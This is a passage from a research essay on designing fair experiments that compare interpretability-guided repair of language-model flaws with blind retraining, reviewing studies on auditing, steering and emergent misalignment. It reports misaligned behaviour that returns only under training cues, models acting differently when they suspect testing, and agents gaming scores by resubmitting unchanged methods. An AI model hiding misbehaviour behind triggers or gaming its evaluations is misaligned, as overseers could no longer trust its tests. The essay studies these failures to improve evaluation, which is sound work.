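| Binding | 52.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Value extraction | 43.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| ChartQA | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

This is a clean comparison of retraining with and without a behavioural diagnosis. The diagnosis added about 3 points overall and 7.5 on binding, the stage where it had the largest effect. It also seems to have prevented the small loss on ChartQA seen after retraining on random examples. But Zhang and colleagues give a single score for each setting, without a margin of error, so differences of a point or so on ChartQA could easily be due to chance.

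The reasoning scores also raise a doubt about the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues had argued that many apparent reasoning errors came from mistakes at earlier stages, partly because Qwen3-8B reasoned correctly 77.6% of the time when it got those stages right. If so, better binding should have led to better reasoning, but the model trained on random examples improved less at binding and more at reasoning, possibly because it saw more reasoning questions. The diagnosis was useful for choosing data but did not fully explain the failure.

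*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats whether a repair works and whether its diagnosis is correct as separate questions. In the EvalRx system, an AI agent examines a model's mistakes, proposes causes and tries repairs. Before testing a proposed cause, the agent must write it down as a specific prediction, along with the statistical test and the smallest effect that would count. It then tries the least invasive repairs first, such as rewording the prompt, and moves on to more complicated ones if those fail. Finally, the system compares the model with the winning repair to the unrepaired model on cases the agent has not seen. The system can read some models' internals, but the causes it proposed in the examples below concern behaviour.

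Two of the examples ended with a supported cause. On ChartQA, a small Gemma model made calculation errors. Having it transcribe the chart and then zoom in raised its accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%, fixing 45 answers and breaking six. On a task of sorting words alphabetically, a small Nemotron model tended to repeat itself and was sensitive to rewording. Telling it to copy the words strictly raised its accuracy from 12.0% to 25.6%, fixing 22 answers and breaking five.

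In the third example, the agent studied mistakes that the same Gemma model made on MMAU, a test of audio understanding. The evidence contradicted one of the agent's three proposed causes and was inconclusive on the other two. The agent still tried a repair, telling the model to verify its answer before committing to it. The repair fixed 30 answers and broke eight, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. The gain was larger than on word sorting, where the agent had found a supported cause. Because no cause was supported here, Liu and colleagues record the repair as one that works for unknown reasons. A paper with looser rules might have presented the 17-point gain as proof that the diagnosis was right.

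The label "supported" is weaker than it sounds because the agent tested its proposed causes on the same cases that had suggested them. Liu and colleagues reused the pool because they found that separate pools were too small to detect real effects. Only the repairs had to pass on fresh cases. EvalRx also had no control arm in which an agent searched for repairs without diagnosing the flaw first. Liu and colleagues leave that comparison, with matched agents and computing budgets, to future work. Even without a diagnosis, most people would try a prompt telling the model to check its answer.

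Neither study compared a behavioural diagnosis with a mechanistic one. Researchers at Anthropic came closer in *Would this change your answer?*, but they measured prediction and did not attempt repairs. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and finds its cause by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B gave 2 to 9 as the range of values that a short function called randomNum would return for the inputs 10 and 2. The correct range was 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

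To turn such experiments into a test, the researchers showed a second AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some versions of the agent could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, up to five times per question. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Each had helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviours.

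The main score was the probability that the agent would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 1,294 claims, the agent scored 0.814 when it saw only the conversation. It scored 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder, and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them. The researchers had another model try overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

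The agent did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder made the agent predict more often that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but they described the feature as causing the behaviour in only three of the 479 cases where it did.

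The paper also reports a smaller test directly relevant to the behavioural arm. The researchers took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had led people to the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the publication, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Guessing a cause is easier than confirming it, but a mechanistic team cannot claim credit for an idea that someone would have had anyway from reading the outputs.

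These results do not rule out an advantage for mechanistic repair. The agents could only read activations, whereas someone diagnosing a flaw for repair would normally also intervene on them. The researchers had to forbid interventions because they would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. The test also included only behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain. In commentary added to the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers expects interpretability to be most useful where such changes are hard to make, for example when a model behaves well because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested.

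Still, the researchers found that most interpretability case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, make no comparison with someone who only read the transcript. On Anthropic's blog, *Would this change your answer?* advises treating causal claims from interpretability tools as suggestive evidence for now. A repair experiment without a behavioural arm would also lack such a comparison. The mechanistic team might beat the blind team only because someone had spent a week studying the flaw for it. The behavioural arm should therefore get an equally skilled investigator who spends the same time on the flaw and can question the model freely, but cannot see its activations or weights.

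### Who knows what, and when

Even with all six arms, people who know which result they want can influence the outcome. Drug trials deal with this by not telling patients or doctors who is receiving the real treatment. A repair experiment can get similar protection by having different people diagnose the flaw, repair the model and score the results.

The diagnosticians should finish their reports before any repair begins and then have no further contact with the repair teams. A coordinator puts the real and sham reports into the same template, with the same length and tone, and assigns them at random. The repair teams know that some reports are false but not which ones. This blinding works only for real and sham reports, because any team would recognise a behavioural report, which describes inputs instead of layers.

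A team may discover that its report is a sham, for instance by switching off the attention heads named in it and finding that the flaw remains. If the experimenter forbids such tests, the experiment would measure the value of the report as written. Allowing them would be closer to real practice, since a sensible developer checks a diagnosis before relying on it. But a team could then discard a sham report and continue as a blind team, which would shrink the gap between the real and sham arms even though the real diagnosis was just as useful. Under either rule, the coordinator should ask each team at the end whether it thought its report was real.

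Researchers often tune their own method for weeks and run the rival at its default settings. To avoid this, the same people, or equally experienced ones, should tune every arm, using development examples that the scorer will not reuse. Each arm also needs more than one team, since a better team might win whichever report it received. If AI agents carry out the repairs, as in EvalRx, the experimenter can run many copies of the same agent, each with no memory of the others. The agent's training data should predate any publication about the flaw, because an agent that has already read an analysis of the 9.11 error, for example, isn't blind whichever report it receives.

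The scorers should receive the repaired models under code names and in random order, mixed with the unrepaired model and the oracle repair. They also need fixed criteria. In CHIVE, the investigating agent defined each behaviour with a single yes-or-no question before running any experiments, and a separate model applied that question unchanged to every response. The model that described each prompt edit had no information about the edit's effect, so its wording could not reveal that effect.

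Before the repairs begin, the experimenter should publish a plan that states:

- the flaws, the arms and the number of teams in each;
- the main comparison, which for the value of a diagnosis is real against sham with the same tool, and for the value of looking inside is mechanistic against behavioural;
- how the score combines removal of the flaw with collateral damage, and how small a difference will count as a tie;
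- what score a team gets if it submits no repair.

*Human Interventions as Labels* gives an example of such a commitment. Before any run, the researchers fixed six criteria and recorded a prediction for each of the ten adapters. For the diagnosis to count as worthwhile, the restricted adapter had to pass four tests with at most a third of the full adapter's trainable parameters, and match or beat the full adapter in one of two specified ways. Fixing these conditions in advance prevented the researchers from looking at mixed results and then choosing the measure on which localisation did better.

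## Matching the budgets

Suppose the team with the report on the 9.11 error wins, but a specialist took two weeks and used several thousand labelled examples to produce that report. The blind team might also have won with another two weeks and the same examples. The experimenter has to count the time and examples used for the diagnosis in the budget of the team that receives it, or give a reason for leaving them out.

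### What each arm can spend

Failing examples, the prompts on which the model shows the flaw, are the easiest resource to equalise. Every arm should draw on the same pool, which should include every example the diagnosticians used. If they studied 500 failures and the blind team gets only 20 of them, the diagnosis draws on 480 cases that the blind team never saw. Labels, or correct answers, need a separate count because they can cost much more than prompts. For example, a thousand medical questions are easy to collect, but a doctor has to answer them. A diagnostician who finds a direction by sorting prompts according to whether they have some property is also using labels.

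Training compute is the arithmetic done during training, and it should include discarded runs. Diagnosis relies more on forward passes, in which the model processes an input without changing its weights. Reading the activations for a prompt takes one forward pass, while testing components by intervention takes at least one per component. Preventive steering, one of the defences against emergent misalignment compared later, also needs some forward passes to find its steering direction.

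Tuning attempts are the different methods and settings that a team tries before it submits one. Extra attempts raise a team's best score even when all the repairs are equally good, because scores are noisy and the team picks the highest. If random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 10 equally good repairs will look about 4.6 points better than it is, on average, and the highest-scoring of 150 about 8 points better. Scoring the chosen repair on fresh inputs removes this bias, but a team with more attempts also has more chances to find a repair that really is better.

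The experimenter should limit evaluations on the validation set, the examples that guide tuning, separately from training, because a team could train one model and score it 20 times, hoping for a lucky result. The experiment with known weight damage, described later, allows at most five evaluations.

Both teams need access to the weights, since retraining changes them, but the blind team works without information about what the weights do. It can still train one layer at a time and keep the best result, as *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* did, but each layer uses up an attempt. In a model with 32 layers, a diagnosis that identifies the right one could save 31 attempts. An experimenter who gave the blind team unlimited attempts would miss this benefit.

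Labour includes the hours that people or AI agents spend on diagnosis, building tools and tuning the repair. Hours are a poor common unit because an agent may work faster than a person and cost much less. Money is a better unit, although it doesn't show differences in skill.

### The compute cost of a diagnosis

Two approximations are enough for a rough compute budget. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because calculating how to change the weights takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens therefore costs about

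6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

LoRA would save about a third of this, since it skips most of the calculations for updating the frozen weights.

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher first has to run the model on a large amount of text and collect its activations. For 1 billion tokens, that costs about

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or roughly 110 times as much as the fine-tuning. Training the autoencoder itself adds less. With 32,768 features and lists of 4,096 activations, it has about 270 million parameters, and the same rule gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. On a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the fine-tuning would take about five minutes and collecting the activations nearly ten hours.

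Other diagnoses need much less compute. Causal tracing of a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes about 320 forward passes, one for each token at each layer. Doing this for 1,000 prompts takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, a third as many as the fine-tuning. The diagnosis in the example needs so much compute because it uses a sparse autoencoder, which mechanistic repair doesn't always require.

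A developer can also reuse an autoencoder to study other flaws in the same model. The cost per repair then depends on how many repairs share it:

| Repairs sharing the autoencoder | Cost of activations per repair (operations) | Equivalent number of fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 111 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 11 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.1 |

Suppose that, once the autoencoder exists, each mechanistic repair takes a third as much compute as a fine-tuning run and works equally well. Each repair then saves 8.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the developer needs about 167 repairs to save as much compute as collecting the activations used. If the developer replaces the model after 20 repairs, blind retraining takes less compute overall. The autoencoder may also become less accurate as repairs change the model's activations, which would limit how many repairs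 could use it.

### Three budget rules

Under a rule of equal total spend, the mechanistic arm's budget includes its tools, and the blind arm can use the same total however it likes. In the example, the blind team could make about 110 extra training runs. This rule favours blind retraining when there is only one flaw to fix, and it suits a developer who has no interpretability tools and doesn't expect to need them again. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because if the team has only 20 failing examples, another hundred training runs on the same 20 might add little.

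Equal marginal spend matches only what each team spends on the new repair and leaves out the cost of existing tools. This favours mechanistic repair, especially when its tools were expensive to build, but it is realistic for developers who can download a ready-made autoencoder. The experimenter must also let the blind arm use existing training data, software and well-tested settings for free.

The experimenter can avoid choosing between these rules by repairing each flaw at several budgets and publishing the whole curve of repair quality against budget. Here is an invented example, with budgets measured in fine-tuning runs and the cost of the tools left out:

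| Budget | Mechanistic repair | Blind retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 70 | 50 |
| 10 runs | 78 | 75 |
| 100 runs | 80 | 85 |

An experiment at only one of these budgets would have shown a large win, a near tie or a loss for mechanistic repair, depending on the budget. A developer who already has the tools can read the scores directly from the full curve. One who has to build an autoencoder for a single repair can add 111 runs to each mechanistic budget. Mechanistic repair then scores 70 at 112 runs, by which point blind retraining has already passed 85. A developer who expects to make 100 repairs would add only about one run per repair.

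Curves are the safest choice because they don't commit the reader to one view of whose budget should include the tools. They require more repairs, though, and plotting one for every resource would require too many. Since sceptics and proponents disagree most about repairs made with little data, the experimenter should at least vary the number of failing examples, and preferably the number of tuning attempts too. The other resources can stay fixed, with the amounts listed. The experimenter should also include the budgets in the plan published before the repairs begin.

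### Pando: equal queries for every method

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compares many interpretability tools while holding one resource equal. The benchmark tests whether a tool helps an AI agent predict what a model will do. The agents made no repairs, but the experiment is a good example of budget matching and includes a curve.

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or flagging a policy violation. Every case had ten fields, such as a car's colour and price. Each copy followed its own randomly chosen decision tree, a set of branching questions about one to four of the fields. One model might flag a violation only when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of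 the time.

For a third of the models, training also taught them to explain their decisions correctly. Another third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on fields that played no part in the rule. The rest received no training in explanation. Zhong and colleagues varied this because a tool can seem useful when the investigator could have got the same information by asking the model. They also put a mathematical limit on what a tool can add. Let Y be the model's answer to a new input X, D the labelled queries, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. The largest possible gain in accuracy is then

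√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the model has explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can help.

Each agent saw the same ten randomly chosen inputs for a model, along with the model's answers, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. Some agents also received the output of one tool, run only on the first ten inputs. GPT-5.1 turned this information into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to those 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

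| Information besides the ten answers | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to small changes in each part of the input. RelP (relevance patching) is a related method that works backwards through the layers to estimate how much each part contributed. Only these two tools helped consistently. When the models' explanations of their own decisions were truthful, asking for them worked better than any tool.

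The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. With three queries, RelP beat the agent without a tool by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false. With ten, the gap was under 5 points, and it narrowed further as Zhong and colleagues increased the number to 50, though the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. Proponents of mechanistic repair would expect this pattern.

But another comparison in the study makes the benefit of using information from inside the models look smaller. A simple program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among those trees. It was right 77.1% of the time for models with no training in explanation and 78.5% of the time for models with false explanations, where it almost matched RelP. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but it used no internal information,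 so a better analysis of the same ten answers could have supplied much of what RelP added.

There is a plausible explanation for why the other tools failed. Zhong and colleagues gave each field an importance score based on each tool's output, then examined what made the scores vary. For RelP, whether the field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation. For the logit lens, belonging to the rule accounted for only about 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly picked up what the input was about, which would have been much the same whatever rule the model had learned.

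More work improved the results only slightly. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the best methods, at a cost of around $600. After 78 experiments, its best version was right 80.6% of the time on the two scenarios it had not worked on, compared with 79.2% for RelP.

Pando matched the number of queries across methods but not the other resources they used. Gradients take extra computation for each query. The sparse autoencoders came ready-made from a Google project, so the study in effect applied the rule of equal marginal spend to them. Their failure to help is more striking because the budget left out the work of training them.

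### Were AuditBench's budgets unequal?

In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator tried to identify the hidden behaviour of each of 56 models. One of Pando's creators has criticised it for comparing methods with very different budgets. The critic says that a method based on a tool called Petri, which had no access to the models' internals, had a large budget, while the sparse autoencoder method had results from only 50 fixed prompts.

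In one arm of the paper's experiment, the researchers used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and scores them for worrying behaviour. They ran it on 106 scenarios, three times each, for up to 15 turns, or at most 4,770 turns per model. They then gave the investigator the 50 most suspicious conversations. For the autoencoder arm, they ran the model on 50 general prompts and gave the investigator a filtered list of active features. In both arms, the investigator could also chat with the model and write up to 25,000 tokens.

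Petri's larger budget didn't give it an advantage. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs with Petri and in 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, and an investigator that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often.

A more important imbalance favoured the methods that won. These methods, which had success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%, used a second AI model to write 20 or 100 prompts per call. The investigator could suggest what the prompts should cover and call the tool again. The autoencoder tool accepted no instructions and always covered the same 50 prompts. Tool outputs also didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens, so the investigator could read hundreds of extra responses within its budget. Some of the advantage of black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs,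 could therefore come from having more prompts and more relevant ones.

The accounting also helped the autoencoder arm, because the researchers used a ready-made autoencoder and didn't count its training toward the budget. A fairer test would let the second AI model choose prompts for the autoencoder too, with the same limit on their number. The published comparison shows which of these setups worked best, but not how useful a sparse autoencoder would be with the same opportunities.

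### Labour when agents can try many fixes

Labour is harder to match when AI agents do the tuning, because each attempt takes little human work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents that proposed and tried out repairs for ten flaws in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Anthropic released an earlier version in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

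For each flaw, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions or another benchmark held back for later. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the flaws. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not test or revise their ideas.

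The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven flaws. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say this selection inflates the figure, and they don't regard the contest as a direct comparison because the human researchers could not iterate.

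The labour costs were closer than these conditions suggest. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and that of a human researcher at $150. Five agents would cost $960 for the full 48 hours, and one idea from a human researcher would cost up to $1,200. Even with equal labour budgets, the agents would therefore have had about 150 attempts and the person one. The agents also used about 75 hours of processor time for training alone.

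#### Did the agents look inside the models?

Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 24% used steering, and many of the methods for jailbreaks edited a direction associated with refusing requests. The winning method for sycophancy counts as a mechanistic repair because it steered a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the model to imitate that copy. The agents were free to combine such methods with ordinary retraining, so we can't tell from the study which approach was better.

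One side experiment on sycophancy comes closer, because Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could try. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, the best method closed 6.0% of the gap with public data and 4.5% when they could create their own. When they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, still without steering, the best method closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%.

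The agents therefore achieved most of the improvement without information about the network's internals. Steering may explain some of the remaining 7.7 points, but the unrestricted agents could also use reinforcement learning and several other methods forbidden in the restricted runs. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers warn that in a related experiment, repeating a condition changed the score by more than the differences of about 6 and 9 points they were trying to measure.

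A blind team can also learn about a model's internals from published research. The agents' best method for deception left part of each layer untouched because earlier work had linked that part to recalling facts. The best human proposal cited an experiment in which transplanting activations had made the same model more resistant to pressure. A repair experiment needs a rule about whether the blind team may use such findings. A program can enforce the rule by checking each proposal before training starts, as Chen and colleagues did with their restrictions.

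#### A fair number of attempts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a good starting idea helps an agent that can make many attempts. They gave 30 groups of agents a human researcher's idea to develop first and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. A mechanistic diagnosis is a kind of starting hint, so its benefit could also disappear if both arms had 150 attempts. Comparing only the final scores would then miss any advantage the diagnosis gave at the start.

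Later attempts may also improve the model less than their scores suggest. For two of the flaws, the researchers used Petri to test the original model, a method from the middle of the rankings and the winner. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5 for deception, the middle-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The sample is small, but it suggests that the gains from the middle of the rankings to the top were mostly on the benchmarks the agents could see.

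Unlimited attempts also encourage agents to exploit chance. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposals, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A limit on evaluations would make this less worthwhile, because each repeat would use up an evaluation that could have tested something new.

Both arms of a repair experiment should use the same agent, with the same spending limit and the same maximum number of scored attempts. Time spent on diagnosis should count against the mechanistic arm's time limit. At a rate of 150 attempts in 48 hours, a 12-hour diagnosis would leave time for about 112. The experimenter should have an outside scorer test each arm's best repair after, say, 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts, without showing the agents the results. If people carry out the repairs, they need the same chance to test and revise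 their ideas, even if they can make only a few attempts.

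## Testing whether the repair holds on new inputs

A repair can work on every example a team has seen and still fail on new inputs. A team might train a model on 200 pairs of decimals, all in the form "Which is bigger, x or y?", until it answers every one correctly. The model might still rank 9.11 above 9.8 when a user asks it to sort a price list. The scorer therefore needs held-out inputs, which played no part in diagnosing, repairing or tuning. These inputs should also vary in how much they differ from the examples the teams worked on.

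### Five levels of test

| Level | What changes | Example for the 9.11 error |
|---|---|---|
| New items | The particular case | 7.6 and 7.13, in the same question |
| New wording | The way of asking | "Put these in ascending order", or the same question in French |
| New domains | The subject | Race times, or doses on a hospital chart |
| Inputs resembling the flaw's origin | The context, which now matches the one where the model learned the flaw | Prices listed in the format of software release notes, if version numbers caused the error |
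| Further training | The model | The same questions after someone fine-tunes the repaired model on customer-service chats |

Testing on new items shows whether the model has only memorised the answers, and changing the wording shows whether the fix depends on a particular phrase. Testing in new domains matters most for a flaw like emergent misalignment, which is broad by definition. The experimenter has to know or guess where the flaw came from to write inputs that resemble its origin. Testing the repair after further training matters because developers often keep training a model after repairing it.

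In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran a hard version of the last test on a mechanistic fix. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that control emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on bad data with a penalty whenever those features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad data. But when they trained for much longer on the bad data, the misalignment returned, and their evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other features or layers. Most developers would train a repaired model on harmless data, which is a milder test. The study used 44 prompts to find the features and a different set to score the results.

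### An early test: wooden wheels

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, compared a direct edit with fine-tuning on image classifiers. Their example is a classifier that makes mistakes on vehicles with wooden wheels. Fine-tuning on pictures of cars with wooden wheels might correct the mistakes on cars, but it was unclear whether the model would then recognise a scooter or truck with the same wheels.

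Their edit treats one layer as a lookup table that converts an incoming pattern of activations (the key) into an outgoing one (the value). The researcher takes a picture of a car and makes a copy in which the wheel is wooden. The key k* is what the layer receives at the wheel in the altered copy, and the value v* is what the layer produces at the wheel in the original. The researcher then makes a small change to the layer's weights, from W to W′, so that

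f(k*; W′) ≈ v*,

where f is the layer's calculation. Later layers then receive roughly the same signal for a wooden wheel as for an ordinary one, and this should hold for any vehicle.

The researchers compared this edit with two forms of fine-tuning on the same altered pictures. One trained only the edited layer, and the other also trained every layer after it. All the pictures came from a single class, such as cars. To test the results on a large scale, the researchers used software to find objects in existing photographs and change their texture. They scored each method by

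errors corrected = (mistakes before − mistakes after) / mistakes before,

which is negative if a repair causes more mistakes than it fixes.

Within the class that supplied the example pictures, the edit and fine-tuning both corrected many errors, even when the test pictures had a different wood texture. Only the edit helped on other classes, a difference that testing on cars alone would not have shown. With three example pictures, the edit often reduced errors on those classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. Extra pictures from the same class often made fine-tuning worse.

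However, the comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Every training picture had the same label, so the model could reduce its errors by learning that wooden wheels mean "car". A blind team could have tried to prevent this by including several kinds of vehicle. Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar problem in another experiment, where pieces of paper with "iPod" written on them fooled a classifier. After fine-tuning, the model could associate that text with the class of the training picture. The edit also used the original picture alongside the altered one, although it did not use the labels.

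The edit's success is also weak evidence about the value of a diagnosis. The researchers chose which layer to edit by trying several on a validation set, and the edit worked even better when they applied it to the whole picture instead of just the wheel. The validation set also included altered pictures from the other classes, so those classes were not entirely new at test time. A stricter test would exclude some classes from tuning.

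### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The fourth level, inputs that resemble the flaw's origin, has produced the clearest evidence that a repair can look complete when it isn't. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment:

- mixing harmless examples into the bad fine-tuning data, also known as interleaving
- training the model on harmless examples afterwards
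- inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt and removes it when the model is in use.

Inoculation prompting is meant to give the model an explanation for the bad examples, so that it does not learn to behave badly in general. The request usually goes in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts.

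The researchers asked each model the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected in earlier work, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collected 100 answers to each. They then asked the questions again with a cue from the training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for some of the main results. The fish result is for one question, and the others are averages over all eight.

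| Remedy | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | The user is bored on a fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| Mixing: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | A request for the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mixing: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | A request for the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
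| Training on 10,000 harmless chats after insecure code | GPT-4o | A request for the answer as a Python string | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Inoculation against false trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | The training prompt, which asks for obviously wrong answers | 0 | 10.4 |
| Inoculation against false trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | A harmless prompt of opposite meaning, which asks for obvious answers | 0 | 2.4 |

The misbehaviour that came back was broad. When a model that had learned to write insecure code saw the coding cue, it wrote more such code and also gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model a general tendency to misbehave and another tied to particular contexts, and that these remedies mainly reduce the general one.

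Of the three remedies, mixing hid the most misalignment. GPT-4o seemed almost sound on the standard questions even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, yet 25.0% of its answers were misaligned when the coding cue was present. Training on harmless data afterwards left much less, with 0.1% misaligned answers on the standard questions (which the paper's discussion rounds to 0%) and 0.41% with the cue. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, that 0.41% is about 10 answers in 2,400, and they came from only two of the questions. Training afterwards is also the only one of the three remedies that repairs a model that already has the flaw, so it is the closest to what a blind team would do. Before any repair, 65% of GPT-4o's answers to prompts that resembled code were misaligned, though those prompts were not identical to the ones used after the repair. Blind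 retraining therefore seems to have removed most of the hidden flaw as well as the visible one, but not all of it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still showed some misalignment under the cue after about 43,000 harmless examples.

It was hard to predict which cues would bring back the trained behavior in inoculated models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from examples that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that prompt, seven of the ten trained models gave Hitler as their name at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when the prompt told the model never to adopt an unexpected character. A prompt that only asked the model to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models and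 raised the rate to 90% in others, although only their random training seeds differed. Because of this variation, an experimenter who tests one model per arm could easily be misled by chance.

A cue can also cause misbehaviour in a model that has no hidden flaw, especially if the cue is a direct request for bad behaviour. To check for this, Dubiński and colleagues gave the same system prompts to the original GPT-4.1 and to a version trained on secure code. A harmless instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" brought out misalignment in the models trained on insecure code with inoculation, but not in either control.

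How the training data was produced also mattered. In another version of the trivia experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 21.6% of the time when a different model had written the false answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in a comparable experiment without reasoning. Neither change eliminated misaligned answers, and Qwen3-32B benefited little from training on its own answers in two of the tests.

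Later studies have adopted this kind of test. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every cue that resembled the training prompts increased misalignment, and cues that negated the original prompt often did too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reused the same system prompts and found that misalignment carried over less when the researchers combined inoculation with training in which the model reports on itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training prompt as a learned trigger and tests models with and without it.

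### Mechanistic fixes may have the same problem

All three remedies Dubiński and colleagues studied work through data or prompts. The researchers left out preventive steering, which a later section compares with inoculation on the same test, so their results don't show that a mechanistic repair would avoid the problem.

Either result is plausible. If every cue produces misbehaviour through the same internal direction, suppressing that direction should work whichever cue appears in the prompt. But a diagnosis based on the standard questions might find only the parts of the network that are active without a cue. A repair based on that diagnosis would then leave the cue-activated route unchanged, as the data and prompt remedies did.

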